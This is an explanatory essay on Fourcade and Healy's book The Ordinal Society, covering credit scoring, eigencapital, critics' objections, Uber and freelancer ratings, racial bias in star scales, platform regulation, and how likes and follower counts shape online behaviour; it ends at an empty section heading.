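# Platform ratings, gig work and online visibility in The Ordinal Society

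## What the book argues about measurement and ranking

*The Ordinal Society* is a work of social theory by the sociologists Marion Fourcade of the University of California, Berkeley, and Kieran Healy of Duke University. Harvard University Press published it in 2024. It examines what happens to a society once computers record much of what people do, and firms and governments use the records to score them. Its examples include familiar measures, such as the ratings Uber passengers give drivers and the number of likes on a post, as well as measures that operate mostly out of sight, such as credit scores.

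The book has an introduction on Silicon Valley and seven chapters. The first three chapters cover the pleasures of digital technology, the drive to collect data and the classification of people. The next two cover markets and finance, and the last two cover selfhood and citizenship. In *Every Relevant Detail*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2025) calls the third chapter the heart of the argument and doubts that the financial fads in the fifth have much to do with ranking.

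In *The Ordinal Society*, Fourcade and Healy call a society ordinal when it is "oriented toward, justified by, and governed through measurement". Software uses data from everyday activity to rank people and match them with opportunities such as loans, jobs, rides and possible partners. Ordinalization is their word for the process of placing people, goods and activities on scales of more and less.

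Fourcade and Healy regard ranking as an old practice. *Seeing like a market* (2017) recounts that American credit agencies graded businesses in the nineteenth century and that New York Life had a numerical rating system for insurance by about 1903. On their account, data collection has since become continuous, records now follow individuals, and organisations can trade those records. The book develops a decade of their earlier work. *Classification Situations* (2013, reprinted 2017) dealt mainly with consumer credit in the United States, *Seeing like a market* generalised the argument to markets as a whole, and the book extends it to politics and the sense of self.

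### From a free service to a price

The chain starts when a company offers a search engine or a social network for free and its users give back data about themselves. Fourcade and Healy call this exchange the Maussian bargain (p. 43), after the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who argued that gifts create obligations to give in return. Céleste Bonnamy (2025), in the review *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society*, illustrates it with a fitness app whose users get a free training programme and in return give a record of how long and how hard they train. The sociologist Michael Sauder (2025), in a review of the same title, describes the bargain more harshly as a market exchange that users mistake for a giveaway.

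Fourcade and Healy are less inclined to see users as dupes. People took to these services eagerly and often remade them. On page 60, in a passage that the website A Working Library quotes, they describe enthusiastic users "overflowing" an application, or using it in ways its makers had not planned. In *The digitalizing process*, the sociologist Nitsan Chorev (2025) thinks this is too lenient on the industry, because people who trade privacy for participation often have poor or misleading information about what they are giving up.

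Companies collect far more data than they can use. On pages 76 and 77 the authors define the data imperative as the belief that an organisation's long-term profits depend on gathering and exploiting data. They argued in 2017 that this collection is partly ceremonial: firms collect because the technology lets them and because everyone else does, and trust that they will find a use for the data later. The records become far more useful once a firm can tell that two of them concern the same person. Nathan Genicot (2024), in *Classer, évaluer, hiérarchiser*, lists some of the markers that allow this matching, including a social security number, a device's serial number and a loyalty card. In the United States the social security number took about sixty years to grow from a New Deal bookkeeping device into something close to a national identifier.

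Analysts then run the joined records through a statistical model to get a number, such as the probability that someone will repay a loan or do well in a job. The book's central distinction is between nominal classification, which sorts things into kinds, and ordinal classification, which places them in an order. In practice, one often produces the other. Somebody picks a threshold on a continuous scale and everyone above it becomes a type of person, as when an IQ cut-off creates the "gifted" child.

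Credit scoring shows how measurement leads to ranking and then to different prices. Starting in the 1970s, federal law barred American lenders from considering characteristics such as race and marital status, and lenders turned to scores computed from each person's record of borrowing and repayment. FICO, the company behind the best-known score, claims that ninety percent of US lending decisions use a version of it. Lenders divide the scale into bands, such as prime and subprime, and set the products and interest rates for each. Loan officers once mostly had to decide whom to approve or reject, but scores allow lenders to accept nearly everybody and charge them different rates.

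The figures in the 2013 article are consistent with this picture but do not prove it. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of the poorest fifth of American households with a transaction account rose from 56 to 75 percent. Payday lenders, whose short-term loans require a bank account and typically cost more than 400 percent a year, grew from 2,000 shops in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. But Fourcade and Healy say that deregulation of interest rates played a large part in that growth. One borrower they quote thought payday loans fair because customers know what they will pay, and added that the lenders take a risk and do no credit checks. Scoring may therefore have done more to push people towards such lenders than to help the lenders choose among them. Credit is also an imperfect model for other kinds of rating, because a credit score predicts behaviour, whereas a customer's rating of a driver records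 an opinion. Genicot wishes the book had made more of this difference.

Fourcade and Healy use the term "classification situation" for the position that such a system assigns to a person. They adapted it from the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that people belong to the same class when the same cause shapes their life chances. Later researchers mostly looked for that cause in jobs and property. In their 2013 article, Fourcade and Healy look instead at consumers and the categories that lenders and other firms invent for them. The book's definition (p. 104) is broader and covers a position in any general system of categories that affects a person's chances in life.

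A good record can also help its owner in more than one setting. For example, a landlord or an employer may take a good credit report as a sign of trustworthiness. The authors treat this advantage as a form of capital in the sense of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used the word for resources such as taste and connections that bring privilege much as money does. In 2017 they called it übercapital or eigencapital, and the book keeps the second name. Eigencapital is the advantage a person gets from how their digital records score and place them. The name alludes to eigenvectors, which analysts use to reduce a large table of measurements to a few underlying dimensions. The authors call people with no score or a hopeless one, who are mostly poor, the lumpenscoretariat.

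People change their behavior when they know they are being measured, an effect sociologists call reactivity. An advice industry, for example, teaches Americans how to raise their credit scores. Firms can manipulate scores too. The 2013 article describes fraudulent companies that file a burst of needless credit inquiries on a customer just before negotiating a loan, which lowers the customer's score and lets the companies charge more. Attention to credit reports also varies by income. In a 2009 survey, 56 percent of people with incomes above $75,000 had obtained a copy of their credit report, compared with 18 percent of those with incomes below $25,000. The survey does not show who then changed their behavior.

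### Why a poor score can be profitable

The 2017 article argues that firms do not always compete for high scorers and avoid the rest. Eigencapital describes a person's standing on various scales, but their value to a given firm depends on how much money it can make from them, and the two can differ widely. Companies pay high prices, for example, for lists of people with gambling problems or with chronic diseases that require medication.

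Credit is again the clearest example. The 2013 article quotes *The Banker*, a British trade magazine, advising banks to stop courting accountants, lawyers and civil servants, who are "reliable but earn the bank peanuts", and to find the customers they used to turn away. Payday lenders depend on borrowers who cannot repay on time, since each extension of the loan brings a new fee. Better data help such a business predict both who will do well out of a product and who will fall for a bad one.

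High scorers still do well. Lenders compete for people who borrow large sums and repay them predictably, and offer them perks that, according to Fourcade and Healy, lower-scoring customers implicitly subsidise. Lenders can therefore profit from both ends of the scale, but being a profitable customer is a very different experience at the top than at the bottom.

### Why the outcomes look deserved

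The argument about blame is the part that goes furthest beyond economics. A score seems to record only behaviour, and most people assume that behaviour follows from choice. A low score therefore looks like the result of bad choices, and the higher price that comes with it looks fair. But the score leaves out luck and circumstance. *Seeing like a market* gives the example of one person who misses a payment through misfortune and another whose parent pays the bill. The scoring treats the first as foolish and the second as prudent.

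On page 237, Fourcade and Healy describe the ideal behind this, that institutions should judge citizens as individuals, by what they do, and not as members of groups. Many people would call that progress, and in lending it did replace some open discrimination. A few pages later, they take up the difficulty that behaviour itself reflects race and income. A system that uses data on neither can still reproduce the gap between groups, now in the form of millions of personal records. In *Tales of light and darkness* (2025), one of their replies to critics, they say they aimed to examine how such systems create intuitions about who deserves what, and so hide structural inequality. They offer no remedy and, to Viljoen's frustration, never quite say what is wrong with ranking as such.

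People whom the authors call "well classified" find the system easy. Their cards work, nobody questions them, and they feel they deserve the convenience. The 2017 article compares them to a gentleman abroad with a letter of introduction. It also describes how one author's credit card failed at a petrol station in a poor part of Oakland and worked a few minutes later in Berkeley. The Oakland clerk, resigned and angry, blamed his station's location.

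The evidence that people blame themselves for being badly classified is more mixed than the theory suggests. Some do, such as the launderette co-owner in the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh's fieldwork, cited in the 2013 article, who says of bank loans, "I wouldn't lend myself no money". But the article also reports focus groups from 2010 in which the answers split by race. Black users of payday loans more often defended the lenders as a necessary service, while white users, who had expected better, spoke of "loans from hell" and felt unfairly treated, which suggests they had not accepted the market's judgment of them. A few focus groups cannot show how common either reaction is, and Fourcade (2021), in *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, concedes that how people experience ranking is an empirical question. She writes that their responses range from panic about surveillance to indifference.

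### Objections and replies

*Ordinal Exchanges* (Healy, 2025) lists two journal symposia on the book. The book's authors answered their critics in both, and the sharpest exchanges appeared in the *Socio-Economic Review*.

Chorev reads eigencapital as a single ranking that does not exist yet but is coming, and asks who would want to build it. A credit card company and a university admissions office need to know different things about a person, so each would do better with its own measure, and detailed modern data makes that easier. Outside China's social credit system, she sees little evidence of a move towards a single number, and she suspects that China, with its centralised government, is the exception.

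In their reply, *Keeping score*, Fourcade and Healy say that they never predicted a single scale for everybody. The United States has many competing credit scores, and China has several social credit systems. A credit score is part of eigencapital as a diploma is part of cultural capital, and neither captures the whole. The earlier texts mostly support them, since the 2017 article already says that übercapital does not come down to one measure. But Chorev's reading has some basis in the same article, which says that übercapital existed mostly as a potential and that tracking and scoring would have to fuse into a more encompassing system for it to come about fully. That is a forecast of integration, if not of a single number, and her question about who gains from it remains a good one. She also asks how online influence turns into money, and they answer that such influence converts more readily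 because it already comes as a number.

The sociologist Greta Krippner, in *Unbundling the ordinal society*, accepts most of the book but finds its thesis too sweeping, as if scoring had replaced every other way of organising social life. Her counterexample is insurance. Insurers still set most prices by group, using categories such as age, gender and marital status, despite much talk of devices that track how a customer drives or sleeps. They have found it hard to combine these categories with individual scores. Krippner would like more attention to places where ranking has stalled or failed.

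Fourcade and Healy reply that scoring is pervasive but not total. It has become a common and often invisible way to allocate things, and increasingly the first one that firms and governments turn to, but social life still extends beyond it. They make two points about insurance. First, the law lets insurers keep their old categories, so they have had less reason to change, though the industry is catching up. Second, setting a price for each group does not differ fundamentally from scoring individuals. Evidence could test the first point. The second weakens their argument more than it helps, because if pricing by age and gender already counts as a kind of scoring, it becomes hard to say what a market without ordinalization would look like.

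In *Varieties of ordinal societies*, Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra asks whether the book's arguments apply beyond the United States and Europe. He points to Mexico and Brazil, where people use Facebook more than Americans do but have no direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a service for monitoring one's own credit. Fourcade and Healy agree that the question is open. Their own 2013 figures suggest variation even within Europe, with about 1.4 credit cards per adult in Britain and 0.17 in France, compared with about 5.2 in the United States.

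## Customer ratings of drivers and other gig workers

Gig workers find their work job by job through an app. They drive passengers, deliver meals, repair houses or design websites. On many platforms, customers rate them afterwards, often with one to five stars. The platform uses these ratings to decide who gets more work, and sometimes on what terms.

Fourcade and Healy use Uber more as an illustration than as a case to investigate. They refer to it in a footnote to the word "übercapital" in their 2017 article, noting that the name also evokes a cab company that rates both drivers and customers. According to the publisher's description of the book, in the Berkeley Public Library catalogue, nobody wants to ride with an unrated cab driver any more. The description includes no evidence for this claim about passengers' expectations.

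Healy discussed drivers again in 2024 on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. He said people first marvel at a technology, such as summoning a car by phone, and later have to live with what it has become. For Uber drivers, that meant platform work with "exploitative dimensions and undertones and entrenched ratings". He did not explain "entrenched", but the word would fit a driver's average, in which an old bad rating can remain for hundreds of trips.

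Chorev wanted the book to say more about how ratings affect gig workers. She suggests that constant monitoring and ranking have given Uber drivers a new habitus, Bourdieu's term for the ingrained habits and outlook that people acquire from their position in life. In her reading, the book mostly considers people who have an easier time online because they seem trustworthy, and they tend to be people who were already well placed. Readers have to turn to other researchers to learn what ranking does to people who depend on it for a living.

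### From five stars to deactivation

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, give a detailed early account of how the ratings worked. Between December 2014 and September 2015 they followed five online forums for Uber drivers, gathered about 1,350 posts, messages and other items, and interviewed seven drivers at length. They acknowledge that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions than other drivers, or have had more trouble. Their study is therefore better evidence of how the system worked than of how most drivers felt about it. Their account, including the thresholds below, describes the system as it was in 2015.

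After each trip, the passenger rated the driver from one to five stars, and Uber averaged the ratings from the driver's last 500 rated trips. Drivers needed an average of around 4.6 to stay on the app, though the figure varied by city. Those who fell below it risked deactivation, Uber's word for suspending drivers or removing them permanently. Some drivers received deactivation notices after low ratings on just their last 25 or 50 trips.

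Uber also tied some pay guarantees to ratings. It offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly income, for example $22 or $40, if they met conditions that typically included accepting 90 percent of ride requests, being online for at least 50 minutes of every hour and keeping a specified high rating on those trips. Uber did not disclose how it chose the drivers who got the offer.

A cut-off of 4.6 out of 5 is stricter than it sounds. A driver with 500 ratings, for example, would have 2,500 points if every passenger gave five stars. An average of 4.6 requires 2,300, so the driver can lose at most 200 points. A one-star rating lowers the total by four points and a four-star rating lowers it by one. The driver's average would therefore fall to 4.6 with 50 one-star ratings, or with 200 four-star ratings, if all the other passengers gave five.

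A passenger who gives four stars probably means that the ride was good, but a driver who received only fours would average 4.0, well below the 4.6 cut-off. A driver at exactly 4.6 would fall below it after a single four if that rating replaced a five in the count. Some drivers in the study put signs in their cars explaining that a four was a failing grade.

The number of trips the company counts also matters a great deal. Over 500 trips, a one-star rating in place of a five-star one lowers the average by less than a hundredth of a star. Over 25 trips, assuming the same cut-off, a driver can lose only ten points before falling below it, and three one-star ratings take away twelve. A driver with a long and excellent record could therefore get into trouble over one bad week.

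The moving average also explains why drivers often complained on the forums that their ratings had fallen although they had changed nothing. A rating falls when an old five drops out of the count and a new four comes in. These dips upset drivers even though they knew that a single rating should hardly matter. A typical comment was "What's the formula to get these results??!" Drivers also protested against ratings they thought unfair, without success.

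The cut-off turns a difference of degree into a difference of kind, as an IQ threshold does. Drivers at 4.59 and 4.61 have given almost the same service, but only the second is safe. The average that Rosenblat and Stark describe does not give more weight to ratings from passengers who have high scores themselves, although Viljoen's *Every Relevant Detail* groups Uber and Lyft with systems that weight assessments in this way. Drivers also do not compete directly with each other, since in principle all of them could stay above 4.6.

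### Passengers as supervisors

Uber had no supervisors riding along with its drivers, and Rosenblat and Stark argue that passengers became, in effect, middle managers. Passengers could follow the car on a map, they saw how the driver behaved, and their ratings decided who kept working. But few knew what standard the company applied, and nobody held them accountable for their ratings. The app also gave them no separate way to rate Uber, so a passenger annoyed by the fare or the software could show it only by giving the driver a low rating.

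Uber still let drivers know what it wanted. Rosenblat (2016), in *Uber's 'Partner-Bosses'*, describes messages that began "Riders give the best ratings to drivers who…" and listed good manners, and a training video in which five-star drivers provided phone chargers or bottled water. When drivers went to court to be recognised as employees, Uber argued that these were suggestions that might or might not improve a rating. That is literally true, but a driver who ignored them risked a lower average and eventually deactivation, so it is hard to see much difference between these suggestions and instructions.

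Hoping for better ratings, drivers bought water and chargers for passengers and tried to judge from a passenger's manner whether to chat or keep quiet. Some ended a trip early to lower the fare. Rosenblat and Stark class much of this as emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings to put a customer at ease. When Uber cut its fares, some drivers talked about no longer paying for snacks and water, but they worried that their ratings would then fall behind other drivers'. This is a much purer form of reactivity than credit scoring produces, not least because Uber drivers received a performance report every week.

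Ratings were only one of the ways Uber controlled its drivers, and abolishing them would have left most of that control in place. A driver had about 15 seconds to accept a request and could not see the destination or the likely fare. Uber expected drivers to accept 80 or 90 percent of requests and, in San Francisco, to cancel no more than 5 percent. It locked drivers out for ten minutes or longer if they declined too many. In Savannah, Georgia, a minimum fare of $5 left the driver with at most $3.20 before expenses. Acceptance and cancellation rates are also scores in the book's broad sense, but hidden destinations and low fares are not, and drivers with a perfect 5.0 rating had no more say over them than other drivers did.

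### The fear of one bad client

The sociologists Alex Wood and Vili Lehdonvirta studied people who work remotely through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, in jobs from data entry to website design. The platforms' algorithms use customer ratings to score and rank freelancers and award labels such as "top-rated". According to *New international research reveals majority of gig economy workers feel under threat* (2022), the University of Bristol's account of the study, about seven in ten worried that unfair client feedback would hurt their future earnings. The detailed figures are 67 percent of 436 workers in Britain and 62 percent of 430 elsewhere in Europe, but the university describes these workers as agreeing that "reputational insecurity" was widespread, which does not necessarily mean they were worried themselves.

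The survey measured what workers feared, not how often they lost work because of a bad review. But Wood and Lehdonvirta also interviewed workers in cities including London, New York and Manila, and found that fear alone could lead them to work unpaid. Some kept making free revisions until the client was happy. Others cancelled the contract and handed over the work for nothing when they sensed that a damaging review was coming. They took these losses whether or not the client would have given a bad rating. The ranking algorithms made matters worse because they were opaque and unstable, so workers couldn't tell how much one bad review would hurt them.

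The results support the idea that ratings discipline workers, but give less support to the book's claim that people tend to see their scores as deserved. The workers in this study feared capricious clients, and the drivers on the forums disputed their ratings and wanted them removed.

### Race, stars and pay

Customers can rate workers unfairly without malice. For *Scale Dichotomization Reduces Customer Racial Discrimination and Income Inequality* (*Nature*, 2025), Sora Jun of Rice University and three colleagues examined 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 customer ratings on a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72, according to *Thumbs Up*, Rice Business' account of the research. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

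A gap of only 0.07 stars could produce a pay gap of 9 percent because the platform used ratings to calculate workers' pay, as *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* explains. Customers also gave five stars about 85 percent of the time, so differences between workers depended on the minority of ratings below five. White workers were 3.5 or 3.9 percentage points more likely to get a perfect rating (Rice Business gives both figures).

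The platform then, without warning, replaced the five stars with thumbs up or thumbs down, which gave the researchers something close to an experiment. They no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income under the new system. Rice Business reports that 95.9 percent of ratings were positive for white workers and 95.4 percent for non-white workers. One of its summary lines limits the result to new workers. That would make sense if earlier workers still had their old star ratings, but Rice Business does not confirm this.

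The researchers think that a two-way choice leads customers to consider only whether the job was done well, so a vague sense that it was not quite worth a five is less likely to affect the rating. They tested this in online experiments where people rated identical work by white or non-white workers. On the five-star scale, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. Using thumbs up or down instead reduced this effect. So did keeping the five stars but telling participants to consider only whether the performance was good or bad, which suggests that the question matters as well as the number of options.

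One objection to cutting a rating scale from five grades to two is that the platform loses information. Jun and her colleagues reply that there was little to lose, since so many customers chose five stars anyway. I expect this to be less true where customers use the whole scale. The field evidence comes from a single platform and covers only men, and the researchers ask for replication.

The finding supports Fourcade and Healy's warning about scores that use no data on race, but the bias arose differently than in their account of lending, because customers introduced it even when the work was identical. The coarser scale did better, which challenges the assumption that finer measurement means fairer treatment. A platform can still rank its workers by their share of thumbs up.

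### Resistance, alone and together

Fourcade and Healy are pessimistic about organised opposition. They write on page 253, in a sentence Krippner quotes, that the spread of ordinal systems into all areas of life "makes a unified challenge difficult to envision, let alone organize". They attribute the difficulty to this spread, not to individual scores setting people against each other. The experience of gig workers can test only part of this claim, because they usually confront one company and one set of scores at a time.

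Much of gig workers' resistance is solitary. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022) summarises research by Lindsey Cameron of Wharton, who spent three years as a worker and customer on a ride-hailing platform, and Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University's Kellogg School, who spent four on a site for freelancers. Workers have the most freedom before a job starts, when the customer cannot yet rate them. Some call ahead to gauge the customer's mood. "I never start the trip for a passenger with a bad attitude," one driver told the researchers. Some freelancers demand five stars as a condition of taking the job.

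Workers have worse options once a job is under way. Some freelancers offer a discount for a high rating, or ask a client they trust to split one project into several contracts so that each gets its own rating. Others abandon a job that is going badly and give up the pay. After the job ends, a worker can only file a dispute or give the customer a low rating in return, and neither is likely to change the score.

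These tactics are a good example of what Fourcade and Healy call overflow, but they don't change the platform's right to use the ratings. They can also backfire. A driver who cancels on rude passengers protects their rating but raises their cancellation rate, and in 2015 Uber could deactivate drivers who cancelled too often.

Drivers have also acted together. One of the forums that Rosenblat and Stark followed had about 5,100 members, who compared screenshots and traded advice. Drivers in California brought a class action against Uber over their status as contractors, and Kellogg Insight reports that former Uber and Lyft drivers in New York have started driver-owned cooperatives. Individual scores therefore do not prevent joint action, and turnover may be a bigger obstacle. Uber's data show that only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active a little over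 a year later. Many drivers also work too few hours to have much reason to organise.

American federal law has been another obstacle, because it protects collective bargaining by employees but not by independent contractors, which is how Uber classifies its drivers. In October 2025 California adopted Assembly Bill 1340, which allows ride-hailing drivers to unionise and bargain over pay and conditions while remaining contractors. This counts against the bleakest reading of page 253, but the law doesn't guarantee drivers a contract, and it leaves the ratings in place.

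Researchers at Oxford also rate the platforms themselves. Their Fairwork programme scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and publishes the results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fairer gig work* counts 716 company ratings in 40 countries since 2018, and more than 400 policy changes by 66 companies that engaged with the project. Companies evidently react to being scored, much as drivers do. But the count comes from the institute that runs the programme, and it does not measure how much any of the changes benefited workers. Companies also have less at stake than drivers, because Fairwork cannot deactivate a company as a platform can deactivate a driver.

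The European Union has regulated how platforms use scores to dismiss workers. Under its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for a review within two weeks. Platforms must also tell workers what their automated systems monitor, including customer ratings, and how those systems reach decisions. These rules protect the self-employed as well as employees.

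Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It will affect drivers mainly through those national laws and the authorities that enforce them. The directive still allows star ratings and cut-offs. A platform may remove a driver whose average falls below 4.6, as long as a person makes the decision and the driver learns why.

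## Follower counts, likes and online standing

Followers are the people who have signed up to see a user's posts, and most social media platforms show the total on the user's profile. Many also show how many people have liked or shared each post. These numbers have no upper limit, and users don't have to reach a minimum. An Uber driver can lose work because of a low rating, but Instagram users don't lose their accounts for having few followers. Someone with 500 followers can only compare that figure with last month's or with somebody else's.

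Migozzi's *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?* (2025) helps to explain why people also tend to want these numbers. Lenders classify subprime borrowers against their will and on grounds the borrowers cannot see, whereas other consumers sign up to be ranked and work to reach a premium tier. Migozzi is thinking mainly of memberships and loyalty schemes, but most people who watch their follower count resemble these willing consumers. Drivers fall somewhere in between, since they chose the work and the ratings came with it. People who post for a living are also in between, since they cannot easily ignore a falling count.

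Likes also differ from ratings in their reward. A good rating keeps a driver's fares coming, while a like brings attention but no money. A few people later manage to sell that attention.

Fourcade and Healy write little about follower counts, likes and online standing. They discuss the like button for about three pages (61 to 63) near the end of the first chapter, in a book whose text runs to page 285. Chorev observes that influencers, people who earn money from their online following, appear only once in the book.

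The passage on the like button is dense, and *Every Relevant Detail* summarises it at some length. Facebook introduced the button in 2009 to move feedback "from a verbal form to something that could be counted" (p. 61). Friends who would have written "congratulations!" under an engagement announcement could now press a button. The company learned which posts were popular, and users formed new expectations about how to show they cared. Because everyone could see the totals, likes also became a kind of social currency. *The Ordinal Society* connects them with "psychological obsessions and competitive frenzy" and with the market in influencers (p. 63).

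Fourcade and Healy return briefly to this theme towards the end of the book. They list social influence among the new measures of merit, alongside punctuality and physical fitness (p. 236), and argue that scoring changes why people do things and turns activities into "metric-chasing games" (p. 253). This is another example of reactivity, but it differs from that of drivers who hand out bottled water to protect their income, because a person chasing likes may have started posting for fun.

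In *The Metric We*, the German sociologist Steffen Mau argues that numbers create new contests, because two people can compete over friends or likes only once somebody counts them. He suspects that anxiety about status, especially in the middle classes, makes people keen on such figures. The figures show them clearly where they stand, but their standing can change at any time. Mau also sees an attraction that critics often miss, which is that having more scales gives a person a better chance of doing well on one of them.

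In principle every Uber driver can stay above a rating of 4.6, but influencers have no passing mark and cannot all be more popular than each other, so their competition has no natural stopping point. The essay *Social Media Platforms are Staged Clout Competitions* compares them with basketball players, who could all have an easier time if everyone gave up playing defence. Influencers who complain on forums about the constant grind could likewise all agree to post less, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain at the others' expense. Forums are a poor guide to how many influencers feel this way, for the same reason that they are a poor guide to drivers.

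### What users asked for

Users built part of this system themselves, as Fourcade and Healy's idea of overflow implies. Early Twitter users typed "RT" and a name to repeat someone else's post. In 2009 the company turned the habit into a retweet button, which made retweets easy to count.

Facebook's users asked for more buttons because a like is an odd response to bad news. The company added emoji reactions, and each one provided a little more information about the post and the person reacting (p. 62). In 2015 the consortium that manages emojis responded to demands for better representation by introducing a choice of skin tones. The Ordinal Society describes this as both a step forward for diversity and a "marvelously compact means" of producing data on users' race or ethnicity (p. 62).

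In both cases users got something they wanted and the companies got better data. For this reason, *The Ordinal Society* rejects the language of colonisation that Shoshana Zuboff uses in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. It still holds the companies partly responsible, saying that Facebook "accommodated and then egged on" people's social impulses (p. 64). But it also describes human societies as driven more by impulse and rivalry than by prudence (p. 67). If so, a like button could readily draw on both, whoever owned it.

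Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, is not run for profit and sells no advertising. It still has follower counts, replies and mentions, a "favourite" button that works like a like, and a "boost" button that works like a retweet. This is only a rough test, but it suggests that advertising is not the only reason social networks have these features.

Mastodon is a limited test of whether these features depend on a profit motive, because many of its users came from Twitter and expected a similar service. Its resemblance to Twitter shows that people will keep the features without a profit motive, but not that they would have invented them all without one. For years, Mastodon's developers left out quote posts, which let users repeat a post with a comment on top, because the founder thought they encouraged hostile behaviour. When the developers added them in 2025, they let authors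 decide who may quote their posts. Mastodon also shows posts from followed accounts chronologically, so a post does not need many likes to reach its author's followers. A company's business model may therefore affect how much depends on the counts more than whether they exist.

### When popularity turns into money

Chorev's complaint about influencers is part of her larger objection that eigencapital directs attention to adding scores together and away from conversion. Capital interested Bourdieu because people could convert one kind into another, as when the newly rich send their children to elite schools. Chorev wants to know what the online equivalent of the elite school is, when online popularity becomes money, and which offline advantages, if any, make a person popular online. She is most curious about surprising cases, in which something of no value offline becomes valuable online.

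In *Keeping score*, Fourcade and Healy call her "absolutely right" to raise conversion and answer with an argument about measurement. Sociologists have usually had to estimate cultural or social capital from outside, using stand-ins such as diplomas or number of contacts. Many of Bourdieu's followers resist even that, because they think such capital builds up over a lifetime and can't be reduced to a figure. Online influence already comes as a number that participants see and use, which makes it easier to exchange for another number, a sum of money. Fourcade and Healy compare this change to a move from shadow prices, which economists estimate for things that nobody trades, to exchange rates, at which people actually trade.

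In 2017, Fourcade and Healy had already listed "social network influence" among their examples of übercapital and stressed that it has a numerical form. Bonnamy finds it somewhat ironic that Bourdieu's symbolic capital is notoriously hard to measure, while digital platforms give sociologists ready-made measures of privilege, though these are partial and deeply problematic.

The argument is right at least that a follower count lets a company compare two people it has never heard of in seconds. Mau similarly contrasts status data with a traditional good name, which often counted only in one town or profession. Prices for sponsored posts also rise with follower counts. According to 2017 figures in *The positive effect of not following others on social media*, "micro" influencers, with between 1,000 and 100,000 followers, charged hundreds of dollars per post, while the biggest names charged hundreds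 of thousands.

But followers are worth money because advertisers want to reach them, not because they can be counted. A daily step count is also a number, and apart from the occasional insurance discount nobody pays for it. Some followers are also worth much more to advertisers than others, so a follower count can't be converted into money at a single exchange rate. According to the same marketing study, micro influencers post about subjects as narrow as bass fishing, and advertisers use them to reach a specific market. A maker of fishing rods might reasonably prefer 5,000 anglers to 50,000 people who like a comedian.

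People also judge online standing by more than follower counts. One study found that people with many followers seemed more influential if they followed few accounts themselves, apparently because this made them look independent. Two people with the same number of followers can therefore differ in standing. Fourcade and Healy's distinction between a person's score and that person's value to a particular firm explains this better than the comparison with exchange rates.

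Many people who attract an audience earn very little from it. After a leak of payment data from the video-streaming site Twitch in 2021, The Wall Street Journal calculated that the top 1 percent of streamers received more than half of what the site paid out. The figures leave out sponsorship and sales made elsewhere, but sponsorship seems unlikely to make the distribution more equal, since sponsors pay more for larger audiences.

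The reply in *Keeping score* leaves Chorev's question about offline advantages open. The 2017 article contains a partial answer: übercapital derives partly from older forms of capital, and high achievers in the scoring economy tend to be high achievers in the real one. The book's clearest case is extreme, since few people can buy a social media company as Elon Musk did. Page 275 describes how Musk, unhappy with the attention his posts were getting, had engineers at Twitter change the algorithm to promote them. *Every Relevant Detail* adds that he reportedly left the 2023 Super Bowl early to have this done, because a post by President Biden had got more likes than his. The anglers suggest that the opposite route exists too, since knowing a great deal about bass can bring a sponsorship online despite being of little use in most of life. Neither example shows which route is more common.

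Attention can also do harm. Chorev mentions a viral video of a white woman who called the police on a Black birdwatcher in New York. The video's millions of views did not help her. Views and shares measure how many people noticed something, but whether that attention amounts to capital depends on what they thought of it.

### Whether likes change what people post

The claim that people act on these counts is easier to test than the claim about capital. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) asked whether people post for likes in roughly the way laboratory animals press a lever for food. Animals press faster when food comes more often, because they then miss more food whenever they pause.

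The theory can be expressed as a trade-off over τ, the time a user waits before the next post. Posting sooner takes more effort, which the model can represent as C/τ, where C is a constant. The user also forgoes likes while waiting, at an average rate R, for a total of Rτ. The sum, C/τ + Rτ, is smallest when τ = √(C/R), so if the rate of likes quadruples, the user should wait half as long.

Lindström and his colleagues compared a learning model built on this trade-off with more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, on Instagram and on forums about fashion and gardening. In line with the model, people posted sooner when likes had been coming in faster. This pattern could have other explanations. Someone on a good holiday, for example, may post more often and get more likes because the pictures are better. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes on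 an imitation social network. Participants posted more quickly when they received more likes, which supports a causal effect, at least over a short session with little at stake.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, William Brady and colleagues (2021) tested whether users who got more likes and shares for outrage went on to express more of it. They used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, and found a small effect. A user who normally got five likes and shares per tweet, and got ten for an outraged one, would be expected to express 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day, or about 41 outraged tweets instead of 40.

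Small effects can add up over months, and politicians with large followings may see far bigger jumps in feedback. Two experiments with 240 participants in total also found that feedback influenced which posts people chose. Users also learned from the people around them, and they paid less attention to likes in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common. The software may have misclassified some tweets, and the researchers had picked users who posted about public controversies, so the result may not hold for people who post about other subjects.

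Both studies support the view that likes shape behaviour, though "competitive frenzy" is a strong term for the effects they found. They also mainly measure how people respond to approval of their own posts, not rivalry with other users. Instagram came closer to testing rivalry in 2019, when it began hiding a post's like total from everyone except the person who posted it in several countries. According to internal company documents reported on by Mike Isaac of The New York Times in 2021, hiding likes did not make teenagers less socially anxious. It also did not lead young users to share more photos, though the company had hoped it would.

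One explanation is that the teenagers could still see, and worry about, their own totals and everyone's follower counts. According to the documents, users also interacted less with posts and advertisements. Instagram therefore had a commercial reason to keep displaying the totals, whatever its users had originally asked for. In May 2021 it let users hide them but left them visible by default.

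## How platforms rank sellers, content and matches

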